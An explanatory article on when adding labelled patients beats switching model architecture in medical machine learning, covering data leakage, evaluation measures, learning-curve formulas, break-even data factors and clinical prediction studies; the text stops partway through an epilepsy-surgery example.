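# When more training data beats a better architecture in medical machine learning, and how to test it

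## Training data, architectures and learning curves

Medical machine learning fits a computer model to the records or images of past patients so that it can estimate, for new patients, things such as a diagnosis, the risk of death or the outline of a tumour. The model's accuracy depends partly on how many patients it learns from and partly on its architecture, meaning how the model is structured. Suppose a hospital team has trained a model on 5,000 labelled chest scans to identify those that show a tumour, and its AUC (a measure of ranking, defined below) is 0.80. The team can afford to pay specialists to label 5,000 more scans or engineers to rebuild the model with a newer architecture, but not both. To choose, the team needs a trustworthy measure of accuracy and some idea of how that measure changes as the training set grows.

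### Measuring a model

Developers divide their cases into three groups. The model learns from the training set, the developers compare settings on the validation set, and the test set, which nobody touches until the end, gives an estimate of accuracy on new patients. Arbet, Brokamp and colleagues (2020), in *Lessons and tips for designing a machine learning study using EHR data*, describe a random 80/20 split between training and test data as the common practice. Some teams add cross-validation, in which each portion of the data takes a turn as the held-out part and the developers average the results. (Clinical papers also use "validation" for a final check on a separate dataset, which is a different thing.)

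The data have to be split into training and test sets by patient, not by image. Two slices of one patient's brain share anatomy, lesion shape and scanner settings, so a model trained on one slice will find the other easier to classify. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured this effect on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients with three types of tumour. They trained four image networks, both with each patient's slices kept together and with slices assigned at random. Random assignment raised balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rates for the three tumour types) by 0.032 to 0.046 and also made the predicted probabilities look better than they were. The error can be much larger. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, found that slice-level splits inflated test accuracy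 by 29% to 55% across four datasets in work on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, as summarised in *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026). Even the smaller increases in the tumour study are about as large as the improvement our hospital team might hope for.

An internal test uses held-out patients from the same hospitals and years as the training data. An external test uses patients from a hospital, region or period absent from training. A model can do well on data close to its training set and poorly elsewhere. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect pneumonia in a public collection of children's chest X-rays, using no pixels, only file properties such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. Its balanced accuracy was 0.992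 in cross-validation within the training pool but 0.496, no better than chance, on the collection's official test images. The file properties had a spurious correlation with the label, meaning a link that held in the training data but did not reflect the disease. The official test images also differ measurably from the training pool, which is known as distribution shift, though the released data do not show why.

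Three performance measures recur in this literature. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. The team's model has an AUC of 0.80, so it orders 80 of every 100 such pairs correctly, compared with 50 for a coin toss. For outlines, researchers use the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If a radiologist and a model each mark 100 pixels and 80 of them coincide, the Dice score is 0.80. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model assigns a 10% risk to each of 100 patients, about ten should turn out to have the disease.

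A model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. Seelaboyina and Khan (2026), in *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It*, trained one network, DenseNet121, in two ways on a public set of chest radiographs, with no patient in more than one split. The AUCs were almost the same, 0.808 and 0.805, but the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was 0.390 for the first model and 0.014 for the second. They attribute the difference in calibration to the loss (the penalty minimised in training), which gave extra weight to positive cases in the first model.

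### Architecture and training recipe

The architecture is the form of the model. Logistic regression adds up weighted measurements; boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees; a convolutional network combines local patterns in an image into larger ones; a transformer learns which parts of its input to relate to each other. The training recipe is everything else that shapes the trained model, including preprocessing, tuning, the loss function, augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and training length.

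The training recipe can determine which architecture appears better. Seelaboyina and Khan also tested EVA-X-S, a small transformer pretrained on about 520,000 unlabelled chest radiographs. Pretraining is a first round of training on a large collection, before developers adapt the model to a particular task. From the same pretrained starting point, EVA-X-S reached an AUC of 0.828 when adapted with its own recipe and 0.798 with the recipe the study used for its conventional networks. The AUC of DenseNet121, an older network, hardly changed between the two recipes. On the same patients, DenseNet121 therefore scored 0.010 higher than EVA-X-S under the conventional networks' recipe and 0.023 lower under EVA-X-S's recipe. The two models also differ in pretraining, so even comparing them under the same recipe doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

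In their summary, Vangala and colleagues similarly suggest that the training recipe matters more than the architecture, but their results from eight pretrained networks do not establish this. Switching between adjusting the whole network to the new task and adjusting only its last layer changed the AUC by 0.044 on average, and by as much as 0.103. They compare this with a spread of 0.026 between architectures, but their own results range from 0.893 for the weakest network to 0.974 for the strongest, a spread of 0.081. The study does show that the ranking of the architectures changes with the recipe.

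Published comparisons often mix the effects of architecture and training recipe, because a new architecture tends to arrive with a new recipe while the older model keeps its old one. Papers also describe the architecture at length but leave training choices at their defaults or mention them only briefly in the methods. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image computing. More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, typically by 0.01 in accuracy or Dice score. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers backed the claim with a significance test. The median classification paper tested on 500 images, but an improvement of 0.01 would need a test set at least eight times larger to be credible. That improvement also looks small beside the 0.030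 in AUC that EVA-X-S gained from a change of recipe alone, although accuracy and AUC are different scales.

For the hospital team, then, "rebuild the model" is really two purchases, and the old architecture might benefit from one of them.

### The learning curve

A learning curve plots a model's performance on fixed test data against the number of training cases. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) distinguishes it from the training curve, which tracks error during a single training run, though many papers use the same name for both. A single training set of 500 patients may produce an unusually high or low error by chance, so the learning curve is defined as an average over training sets of the same size. If A is the learning method (architecture and training recipe), S is a random training set of n cases, and R is the error on new patients, the learning curve is the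 expected value of R(A(S)) for each n.

Measured curves often follow a simple formula, a power law with an offset:

error = c + a·n^(−b)

Here n is the number of training cases. The error can be any measure that falls as the model improves, such as 1 − AUC, which is 0.20 for the team's model. The floor, c, is the error that remains however many cases of the same kind the team adds. The rest, a·n^(−b), is the reducible error. The scale, a, sets its size at a given n, and the exponent, b, sets how fast it shrinks as n grows.

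Ding (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, fitted this formula to results from 127 graduate students, who each ran the same protocol on three of 18 datasets. They trained on nested subsets, so each larger training set contained all the smaller ones. The formula described most of the curves well (R² was above 0.8 for 77.7% of them), and the median exponent among the good fits was 0.495.

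If the exponent is about one half, doubling the training set multiplies the reducible error by 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71. The team's error (1 − AUC) is 0.20 at 5,000 scans. If the floor is 0.10, the reducible error is 0.10, and 5,000 more scans would cut it to 0.071, raising the AUC to about 0.83. If the floor is 0.18, only 0.02 is reducible, and the same scans would remove 0.006 of it, raising the AUC to 0.806. The AUC at 5,000 scans is 0.80 in both cases, so the team needs more than that one measurement to decide what to buy.

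Logarithmic axes make the pattern easier to see. Subtract the floor from both sides and take logarithms:

log(error − c) = log a − b·log n

This is the equation of a straight line in log n with slope −b, so each doubling of n lowers the line by the same amount. But each doubling takes more data than the last. The team needs 5,000 more scans for the first, 10,000 for the second and 20,000 for the third. If the vertical axis shows the whole error and not just the reducible part, the line bends and levels off towards c. Nobody knows c beforehand, so a team has to estimate it by fitting the formula to results at several training-set sizes.

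The choice between data and architecture depends on what makes up the floor. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, separates the smallest error that any model could reach from the smallest error within one class of models. The first depends on the measurements. If two patients have identical scans and only one has the disease, no model can classify both correctly. The second can be higher because the class may be unable to express the real pattern. A better architecture can reduce the gap between the two, but more cases of the same kind cannot. Getting below the first limit requires measuring something new about the patients. Ding concludes that when the fitted floor is above the target error, the remedy is better input features, a different loss or another class of model.

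The three numbers depend on the recipe as well as the architecture. Ding's students all used the same protocol and random seed but made their own decisions about details such as missing values, and the fitted exponent varied by about 14% between students.

Viering and Loog regard the power law as a good candidate for modelling learning curves, but conclude that no single formula fits them all. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of such curves, documents more irregularities than researchers had expected. One example is peaking, where the error falls, then rises, then falls again as the training set grows.

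### Where the preference for data comes from

The belief that data beats algorithms owes much to *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001), a Microsoft Research study of a grammar-checking task, choosing between easily confused words such as "then" and "than". Researchers had previously trained methods for this task on a million words or less. Before trying to invent a better method, Banko and Brill trained four simple existing ones on growing portions of a billion-word collection. They tested them on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, a source they had excluded from the training text. Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in training text.

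*Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper by Banko and Brill, reports that the worst algorithm trained on about 20 million words of text outperformed the best trained on one million. The ranking also changed with the amount of data. A trivial program that counted neighbouring words was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. A learning curve drawn only up to a million words seemed to be levelling off, and would have persuaded most people to stop collecting data.

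Banko and Brill suggested that their field reconsider how it divided its money between algorithms and text, but they did not claim that more text would fix every error. They examined the errors that one algorithm still made after a billion words and judged that more text might fix 57% of them, but that in 42% the neighbouring words did not contain the answer. The errors in that second group are a floor in the sense of the formula. *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, a reply to their work, reported that for some words even the estimated frequency had not stabilised after a billion words.

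In 2009, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira of Google argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that simple models with a great deal of data regularly beat elaborate models with less. Their main examples were machine translation and speech recognition. They attributed the success in these fields to the huge number of existing examples of input and correct output, which people produce every day when they translate documents and transcribe speech for their own purposes. When a task needs skilled annotation, they wrote, labels are slow and expensive to acquire, and experts have trouble agreeing on them. They recommended using available data rather than hoping for more labels.

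Medical data is usually expensive to label. In Banko and Brill's task the labels were free, since any well-edited text already contains the right word. But they estimated that checking even routine grammatical tags for a billion words would cost $15 million in labour, at $10 an hour and between five and six seconds a tag. A specialist who outlines tumours costs more per hour and needs longer per case. Hospital records contain cheap labels, but these can mislead. Arbet and colleagues point out that a diagnosis code for coronary artery disease may mean only that a doctor investigated the disease and ruled it out.

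When an outcome is rare, the total number of cases is a misleading measure of how much data a model has to learn from. The chest X-ray test set that Seelaboyina and Khan used has 25,596 images, of which 86 show a hernia. At that rate, labelling 5,000 more scans would add only about 17 useful examples for a model that has to detect hernias.

Medical datasets tend to grow by adding other hospitals, because a single hospital often has little data. The intensive-care database studied in *The Data Addition Dilemma* holds 200,859 patient stays from 208 American hospitals, an average of fewer than a thousand per hospital. Combining data is difficult. Privacy rules limit what a hospital can share, and Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) observe that collaborations between institutions take years of planning and complicated work on common standards. Each added hospital also brings different patients, equipment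 and record-keeping habits, but the formula for the learning curve assumes that all cases come from the same population. A team that doubles its training set by adding a second hospital changes the population as well as n, and Shen and colleagues found that this sometimes makes the model less accurate.

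## How extra data and a new architecture each move the learning curve

Labeling more scans moves the hospital team to the right along its current learning curve, while switching to a new architecture gives it a different curve. The new curve may have a smaller scale a, a larger exponent b, a lower floor c, or some combination of these. The number of extra scans that would give the same improvement as the new architecture depends heavily on which of these change.

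### When only the scale changes

Take two architectures with the same exponent and the same floor. Trained on n cases, the new one has an error of c + a_new·n^(−b). The old one needs a larger number of cases, N, to match it:

c + a_old·N^(−b) = c + a_new·n^(−b)

The floor appears on both sides and cancels. Rearranging gives (N/n)^b = a_old/a_new, and therefore

N/n = (a_old/a_new)^(1/b)

This ratio is the break-even data factor, the multiple by which the training set must grow for the old architecture to match the new one. It does not depend on n, so a factor of 1.3 means 30% more cases whether a team has 500 or 500,000.

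| Exponent b | New architecture cuts reducible error by 10% | by 25% | by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.69 | 4.2 | 32 |
| 0.3 | 1.42 | 2.6 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.30 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 1.8 | 4.0 |

Architecture matters more where the learning curve is shallow, because extra cases then reduce error only slightly. To match the gain from doubling the data, a new architecture has to cut the reducible error by 29% if the curve's exponent is 0.5, but only by 13% if it is 0.2.

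These percentages refer to the reducible error, whereas papers report the total, so converting a published improvement into an equivalent number of extra patients requires an estimate of the floor. Suppose a new architecture raises the hospital team's AUC from 0.80 to 0.81, and the exponent is 0.5. If the floor is 0.10, the architecture has removed a tenth of the reducible error, and the old model could match it with about 1,200 more scans. If the floor is 0.18, the architecture has removed half of the reducible error, and the old model would need 15,000 more scans.

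For several years the best evidence suggested that a new architecture usually changed the scale of the learning curve but not its exponent. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at Baidu used roughly 50 years of processor time to draw learning curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They doubled the training set repeatedly and searched for the best model size at each step. Two speech recognisers with different designs had the same exponent, 0.299, to within 1%. Recurrent networks of different designs for predicting the next word shared an exponent of about 0.066. Changing the optimiser lowered one curve by about 5% and left its exponent almost unchanged. Hestness and colleagues wrote that they had yet to find anything that affected the exponent.

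The exponent varied between tasks, from about 0.07 to 0.35. On a curve as shallow as the one for word prediction, with a negligible floor, an architecture that cut error by 10% would be worth five times the data. The exponent also varied with the measure of error. For the same image classifiers, it was 0.309 when only the model's first guess counted and 0.488 when any of its top five guesses could be right. A team that has fitted a curve to one measure therefore can't reuse the exponent for another.

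Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, made the break-even argument in the same form as above and tested it on English-to-German translation with up to 512 million sentence pairs. They fitted a slightly different formula, L = α(1/D + C)^p, where L is the test loss, D the number of sentence pairs in millions, α the scale and p the exponent. While D is small, 1/D is much larger than C and the formula behaves like a·n^(−b). As D grows, the loss levels off at αC^p. One exponent, 0.285, fitted all three architectures they compared: a standard transformer, a hybrid whose second half was an older recurrent network, and a transformer with a single stack of layers and an extra training objective. Based on the fitted scales, the hybrid needed 1.08 times as much data as the standard transformer, which needed 1.33 times as much as the single-stack one.

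They also changed the quality of the data. Removing poor sentence pairs from a web-crawled collection changed the scale but not the exponent or the floor. The fitted scales imply that about 1.8 times as much unfiltered text would work as well as text cleaned with the better of the two filters. More data could not always make up for noise, however, so adding lower-quality cases can put a team on a worse learning curve. Corrupting the output sentences, the equivalent of wrong labels, more than doubled the fitted floor. Replacing the human-written input sentences with machine translations lowered the exponent from 0.271 to 0.198.

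*Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (Ilse, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) cites Bansal and colleagues' study as evidence that dataset size matters more than architecture in translation, and gives such findings as one reason for varying only the amount of data in its own study of chest X-rays. That claim is broader than the translation results support, because Bansal and colleagues compared three fairly similar networks of about 300 million parameters each and warned that the pattern might not hold for very different classes of architecture.

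### When the exponent changes

If the new architecture has a larger exponent, its curve is steeper and the two curves can cross. For example, if the old architecture has an error of 0.5·n^(−0.3) and the new one has an error of 1.0·n^(−0.4), with no floor, setting them equal gives n^0.1 = 2. The curves therefore cross at n = 2^10 = 1,024 cases, where both errors are 0.0625. The old architecture is better with 100 cases (0.126 against 0.158), and the new one is better with 10,000 (0.025 against 0.032).

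The break-even data factor then changes with the number of cases, n. In this example it equals (n/1,024)^(1/3), which is 2.1 at 10,000 cases and 4.6 at 100,000. Below 1,024 cases it is less than one, meaning the new architecture performs worse than the old one. A team with 500 patients would therefore be right to reject the new architecture at that size, but might never test it again.

The crossing point is hard to predict. The curves cross at n = (a_new/a_old)^(1/(b_new − b_old)), so when the exponents are close, a small change in either one can move the crossing point a long way. If the new architecture's exponent were 0.35 instead of 0.40, the curves would cross at 2^20, or just over a million cases. That is a 12.5% change in the exponent, less than the 14% by which Ding's students differed when they followed the same protocol.

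Newer studies have found architectures that do change the exponent. The clearest result for training data is from chemistry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures to predict each molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. One network had to learn this rule from examples, while the other three had it built into their structure to different degrees. The data exponents were 0.31 for the unconstrained network and 0.39, 0.50 and 0.75 for the others, with floors close to zero. To halve its error, the unconstrained network needs about nine times as much data, while the network with the 0.75 exponent needs about two and a half times as much.

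Augmentation did not produce the same benefit. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the unconstrained network repeatedly on 1% of the molecules, adding altered copies prevented overfitting, but the network still fell further behind the best one as they used more computing power. The comparison is weaker because they took each curve from checkpoints during one pass through the data, without retraining at every size. They also tuned three of the networks themselves but borrowed the settings for the fourth, which had the highest exponent. Still, a range of exponents from 0.31 to 0.75 is hard to explain by tuning alone.

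Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with artificial data in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*. They generated sequences from random grammars, in which each symbol expands into a group of neighbouring symbols over several levels, and trained networks to predict the last symbol. Convolutional networks improved faster with more data than transformers because they focus on local patterns and use the same weights at every position, which matches how these grammars build sequences.

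For large language models, the evidence concerns computing power, not the number of training cases. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) tuned a separate recipe for each architecture and found several changes that improved the exponent. The most effective was adding layers during training, which is arguably as much a part of the recipe as of the architecture. To match a model trained this way, a standard transformer needed 1.55 times the computing power at one budget and 1.8 times at a budget twelve times larger. Chen and colleagues add that improvements in the constant are still more common than improvements in the exponent.

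These results are compatible with the older ones if the exponent depends on how well an architecture fits the structure of the task. Wang (2026) develops this idea in *Coupled Scaling*, a mainly theoretical paper, and predicts that different tasks will favor different architectures with the steeper curve, but has not yet tested the prediction. For a medical team, the idea suggests that replacing one general-purpose image network with another will mostly change the scale. An architecture that builds in a true property of the measurements is more likely to change the exponent, but a chest scan has a fixed top, bottom, left and right, so it has no property as exact as a molecule's symmetry.

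### When the floor changes

Suppose the hospital team's current architecture has a floor of 0.12 and a new one has a floor of 0.10. Both have an exponent of 0.5 and the same scale, and with 5,000 scans the old model's error is 0.20 and the new model's is 0.18. The old model needs about 8,900 scans to reach 0.18, a break-even factor of 1.8. With 20,000 scans the new model's error is 0.14, and the old one needs 80,000 to match it, a factor of four. With 80,000 scans the new model reaches 0.12, which the old model can approach but never reach, however many scans the team buys.

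Sometimes the model's size alone sets the floor. In the Baidu experiments, a speech recogniser with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of recorded speech, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. Versions with tens of millions of parameters kept improving well beyond that. A team whose curve has gone flat can test for this by training a larger version of the network on the same cases.

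Curves with equal exponents can also cross if their floors differ. In the translation study, the single-stack transformer had the better scale but a higher floor, 0.97 against 0.87 for the standard transformer. According to the fitted formulas, the curves cross at about 9.5 million sentence pairs. The constant factor of 1.33 therefore holds only for training sets well below that size. Above the crossing, the standard transformer is the better choice.

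The floor is also the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small language models hundreds of times with different settings and fitted curves to independent samples of the results. The curves agreed well near the data, but their floors varied widely. This uncertainty affected their comparison of two versions of the transformer that differ in where they place a normalising step. The version that normalises first was better within the range tested. Beyond that range, the curves predicted that the other version would eventually overtake it if each was assumed to have its own floor, but not if they were assumed to share one.

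Poor tuning can hide the curve. Lourie and colleagues could not estimate a reliable curve with four or even 16 combinations of settings per model size. With 64 the curve was visible but imprecise, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately. The smallest models were the most sensitive to their settings. A new architecture may look worse on a small training run only because it has had less tuning than the old one, whose good settings are already well known.

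### Where the formula breaks down

All of this assumes that the error follows a power law with an offset. Such a curve can only fall and flatten out, so it cannot describe error that rises, or that stays level for a while and then drops. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proposed a formula that smoothly joins several power-law segments, and tested how well it predicted results at larger scales from those at smaller ones. The formula gave the best forecast on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, compared with 4% and 5% for the power law with an offset.

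The standard formula did poorly there, but a clinical team can't easily switch to the alternative. Each bend adds three constants, so a curve with one bend has six, and a team that has trained at only six sizes could fit it to almost any results. The team also couldn't detect a bend beyond its largest training set. The standard formula works reasonably well over a short range, such as one doubling, but is closer to a guess over a factor of 50.

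Some models break the pattern far more often than others. In *LCDB 1.1*, which covers 265 tabular datasets, about 14% of the curves rose significantly somewhere or failed to show steadily diminishing returns. The share was 1.9% for gradient-boosted trees and 5.3% for logistic regression, but 27.9% for a basic neural network. Crossing curves also caused problems for a popular model-selection shortcut, which trains all the candidates on a small sample, drops the worst and trains the rest on more data, because it can drop the model that would have ended up performing best.

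Teams that start from a pretrained model may also be unable to predict its performance on their task from its pretraining loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks for language models and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 as pretraining loss fell. The other tasks showed sudden jumps, reversals, noise or no trend. This finding doesn't cover how performance changes with the number of labelled cases, so it isn't a reason to avoid drawing a learning curve for the clinical task.

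### A biomedical example: drug response in cancer cells

In *Learning curves for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines*, Partin, Brettin and colleagues (2021) plotted learning curves for four models on each of four datasets. Each case pairs a laboratory line of cancer cells with a drug. The models use the activity of 976 genes and a description of the drug molecule to predict how strongly the drug suppresses the cells, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of the models were boosted trees, one with default settings and one with tuned settings. The other two were neural networks of almost identical size. The single-input network received the gene and drug data as one list, while the two-branch network processed them separately before combining them. For each of 20 random splits of the data, the researchers trained the models on nested subsets and measured the average error on held-out pairs.

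On the two datasets from the Genomics of Drug Sensitivity in Cancer project (GDSC1 and GDSC2), the tuned trees did best at the smaller training sizes, but both networks overtook them as the training set grew. With all the training data, the two-branch network had the lowest error on all four datasets. The fitted curves also predict how each model would perform with twice as much data, so the benefit of more data can be compared with the benefit of a new architecture.

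| Dataset | Training pairs | Tuned trees | Tuned trees, data doubled (forecast) | Single-input network | Single-input network, data doubled (forecast) | Two-branch network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDSC1 | 115,863 | 0.0611 | 0.0586 | 0.0602 | 0.0560 | 0.0574 |
| GDSC2 | 78,423 | 0.0518 | 0.0496 | 0.0512 | 0.0478 | 0.0509 |
| CTRP | 203,650 | 0.0429 | 0.0407 | 0.0384 | 0.0345 | 0.0355 |
| NCI-60 | 675,000 | 0.0326 | 0.0313 | 0.0333 | 0.0311 | 0.0321 |

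If a team uses tuned trees, switching to the two-branch network helps more than doubling the data on GDSC1 and CTRP, but less on GDSC2 and NCI-60. If the team already uses the single-input network, doubling the data helps more than switching on all four datasets. The value of a new architecture depends on the model it replaces, and the better choice can differ even between closely related datasets.

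The default trees show how a weak baseline can mislead. Their curves had almost levelled off, and the forecast gain from doubling the data was less than 1% on every dataset, but tuning the same architecture cut the error by between 8% and 41%. A team that had drawn only the default curve might have concluded that boosted trees had reached their limit, when the limit came largely from the default settings.

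Partin and colleagues tested extra data under favourable conditions. They split the pairs of cell lines and drugs at random, so the same cell lines and drugs can appear in both training and test sets. Their curves are therefore weak evidence of accuracy on a new cell line. The number of pairs also overstates the biological variety in the data. The NCI-60 dataset has 750,000 measurements from only 59 cell lines, so its training set could double in size without adding a new cell line.

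## Evidence from patient records and clinical prediction models

The drug-response models had 976 gene measurements for every case, whereas a clinical prediction model usually has perhaps ten to forty variables per patient, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and earlier diagnoses. It uses these to estimate the risk of an event such as death or readmission. On data like this, logistic regression, a statistical method that long predates modern machine learning, has been hard to beat with newer architectures.

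### Why simple models suit clinical tables

Logistic regression estimates the probability p of the event with the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = β0 + β1·x1 + β2·x2 + … + βk·xk

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, the x's are the patient's values on the k predictors, and each coefficient β is the change in the log odds for a one-unit increase in its predictor. Because the effects add up, the model can't represent an interaction, such as a drug that is dangerous only for patients with kidney failure, unless the analyst includes a term for it. Boosted trees and neural networks can find interactions and curved effects on their own, but they also have to learn straight-line effects from the data, whereas logistic regression assumes them from the start.

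When an outcome is rare, any of these models has few events to learn from. Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 admissions and 5% of the patients died. A model with ten predictors would have 100 deaths to learn from, or ten events per variable. Adding a term for every pair of predictors would add 45 coefficients and reduce that ratio to below two.

Logistic regression quickly reaches its lowest error as training data is added, and a flexible model will overtake it with more data only if interactions and nonlinear effects matter. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, argue that tabular clinical data tends to favour logistic regression because samples are small to moderate, measurements are noisy, and the few predictors have mostly linear effects.

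### How many patients each method needs

Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014) measured how many events per variable five methods needed in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, which they believed was the first such comparison for medical prediction. They started with 1,282 patients with head and neck cancer, 1,731 with traumatic brain injury and 3,181 with minor head injury, and copied each group between 6 and 20 times to make a large artificial one. They then fitted each method to the artificial group and used that method's predicted risks to generate new outcomes at random, so that each method in turn supplied the true pattern. They trained all five methods on samples of increasing size from one half of the artificial group and tested them on the other half.

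Logistic regression reached a stable AUC at about 20 to 50 events per variable. The neural network, the random forest (an average of many decision trees) and the support vector machine (which looks for the best boundary between two classes) were still unstable above 200. In the cancer and brain-injury groups, logistic regression needed the fewest events per variable to stabilize, even when another method had generated the outcomes. Its final AUC was often good, too. When a neural network had generated the outcomes for the cancer patients, logistic regression finished with an AUC of 0.802 and the neural network with 0.804. The random forest had a clearer advantage on outcomes generated by a random forest, with an AUC of 0.929 against 0.880 for logistic regression.

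The study measured data hunger by optimism, the AUC on the training patients minus the AUC on the test patients. The random forest did worst on this measure. In the cancer group, it needed 850 events per variable to bring optimism below 0.01 on outcomes generated by its own kind of model, and its optimism never fell that low on the other outcomes. But a random forest normally fits its training cases almost perfectly, so high optimism doesn't mean poor predictions, and van der Ploeg and colleagues note that its AUC on test patients was similar to that of logistic regression. The slow rise in test AUC is better evidence for their conclusion that such methods need very large datasets. The copying of patients probably doesn't explain the slow rise, because it put copies of the same person in both the training and test halves, which should help the flexible methods if it helps any.

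Ten years later, Silvey and Liu studied 16 datasets of 70,000 to 1,000,000 patients, with 8 to 39 predictors, in *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data* (2024). They added XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees. For each method, they fitted a learning curve to find how many cases it needed to come within 0.02 of its full-dataset AUC. The median was 696 for logistic regression, 3,404 for random forests, 9,960 for XGBoost and 12,298 for neural networks. In events per variable, the averages were 11, 231, 205 and 342, in the same order.

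These figures show how soon each method approaches its own best result, which may be poor. Five of the datasets show how much the methods' best results differ.

| Dataset | Logistic regression: cases needed | Logistic regression: full-data AUC | XGBoost: cases needed | XGBoost: full-data AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (2022 survey) | 6,768 | 0.809 | 30,534 | 0.815 |
| Diabetes | 1,140 | 0.822 | 9,306 | 0.829 |
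| Cardiovascular disease | 363 | 0.784 | 4,341 | 0.802 |
| Cholesterol | 1,368 | 0.669 | 65,556 | 0.736 |
| Breast tumour | 558 | 0.682 | 19,668 | 0.777 |

On the heart disease data, XGBoost with 30,534 cases has an AUC of about 0.795, still below the final AUC of logistic regression. On the breast tumour data, logistic regression has an AUC of only 0.682 with more than 100,000 cases, while XGBoost passes 0.75 with fewer than 20,000. A team using logistic regression on the breast tumour data should change the model instead of collecting data from more patients.

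Such cases may be rarer in practice than in the study. Logistic regression scored 0.028 lower than XGBoost on average, but eight of the 16 datasets are artificial, generated from statistical models of smaller real ones. The eight appear to be the breast tumour set and the seven sets with exactly a million rows. If so, the average gap is 0.044 on the artificial data and 0.012 on the real data, and all three datasets with a gap above 0.05 are artificial.

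Flexible methods also needed the most data on those three datasets, where they had the most to gain. The required number of cases was about 4 times higher for XGBoost, 7 times for neural networks and 16 times for random forests. Every method needed more cases when the outcome was rare. Each additional percentage point in the rarer class's share reduced the number of cases needed by 4% to 7%.

These numbers depend on how the models were set up and trained. Silvey and Liu left XGBoost and the random forest at their default settings, and their neural network had a single layer of 20 units. Tuning greatly improved the boosted trees in the drug-response study, so a well-tuned model might need fewer patients than the reported medians.

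### What the last patients add

Insurance databases hold so many patients that a model may not need all of them for training. In *How little data do we need for patient-level prediction?*, John, Kors and colleagues (2020) studied 81 prediction problems, such as the risk of stroke in the year after a patient starts treatment for high blood pressure, in three American claims databases. After excluding problems with too few events, they had 227 learning curves built from 17,248 models. Each curve showed how performance changed as the training set grew, using nested subsets of the data and one fixed test set. Every model was a LASSO logistic regression, which penalises large coefficients and sets most of them to zero, so it could select from more than 60,000 candidate predictors.

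| Loss of AUC the team accepts | Median share of the data it can drop | Growth in data needed to win the loss back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 1.1 times |
| 0.005 | 37.3% | 1.6 times |
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 2.4 times |
| 0.02 | 78.5% | 4.7 times |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. A team that keeps 41.5% of its patients needs 2.4 times as many to return to the full set. In these databases, a new architecture that raised the AUC by 0.01 would therefore help more than doubling the data. This is a rough estimate, because the amount of data a team could drop varied widely between problems.

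A single hospital with 300 events could not make the same reduction in training data. The typical problem in these databases had between about 2,700 and 17,000 events, depending on the database and the patient group. John and colleagues also measured every loss relative to the AUC at the largest training size, although some curves were still rising there. Their result therefore covers only the training sizes they tested and doesn't show where performance would level off.

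Training on more data also increased the number of predictors in the models. The median model used 588 predictors when trained on all the patients, compared with 181 when a loss of 0.02 was tolerated. A hospital that wants to use the model has to record all of its predictors, so the extra accuracy requires more recording as well as more patients.

### Three options tested on one group of patients

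Eriksson, Ripart and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting seizure outcome after epilepsy surgery*, compared a more complex model, a larger sample and a better choice of predictors. They collected the records of 797 children who had a first operation for epilepsy at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London between 2000 and 2018. Of the 709 children whose outcome a year later was known, 67% were free of seizures. The predictors included the child's age when the epilepsy began, the number of drugs the child had tried and the MRI diagnosis.

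Changing the model made no detectable difference. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.72, and XGBoost and a small neural network each had 0.70. All three were correct for 71% or 72% of the children, compared with 67% for predicting success for every child. However, the AUC of logistic regression ranged from 0.64 to 0.82 across the ten cross-validation folds, so a real advantage of 0.02 for any of the models could easily have gone undetected.

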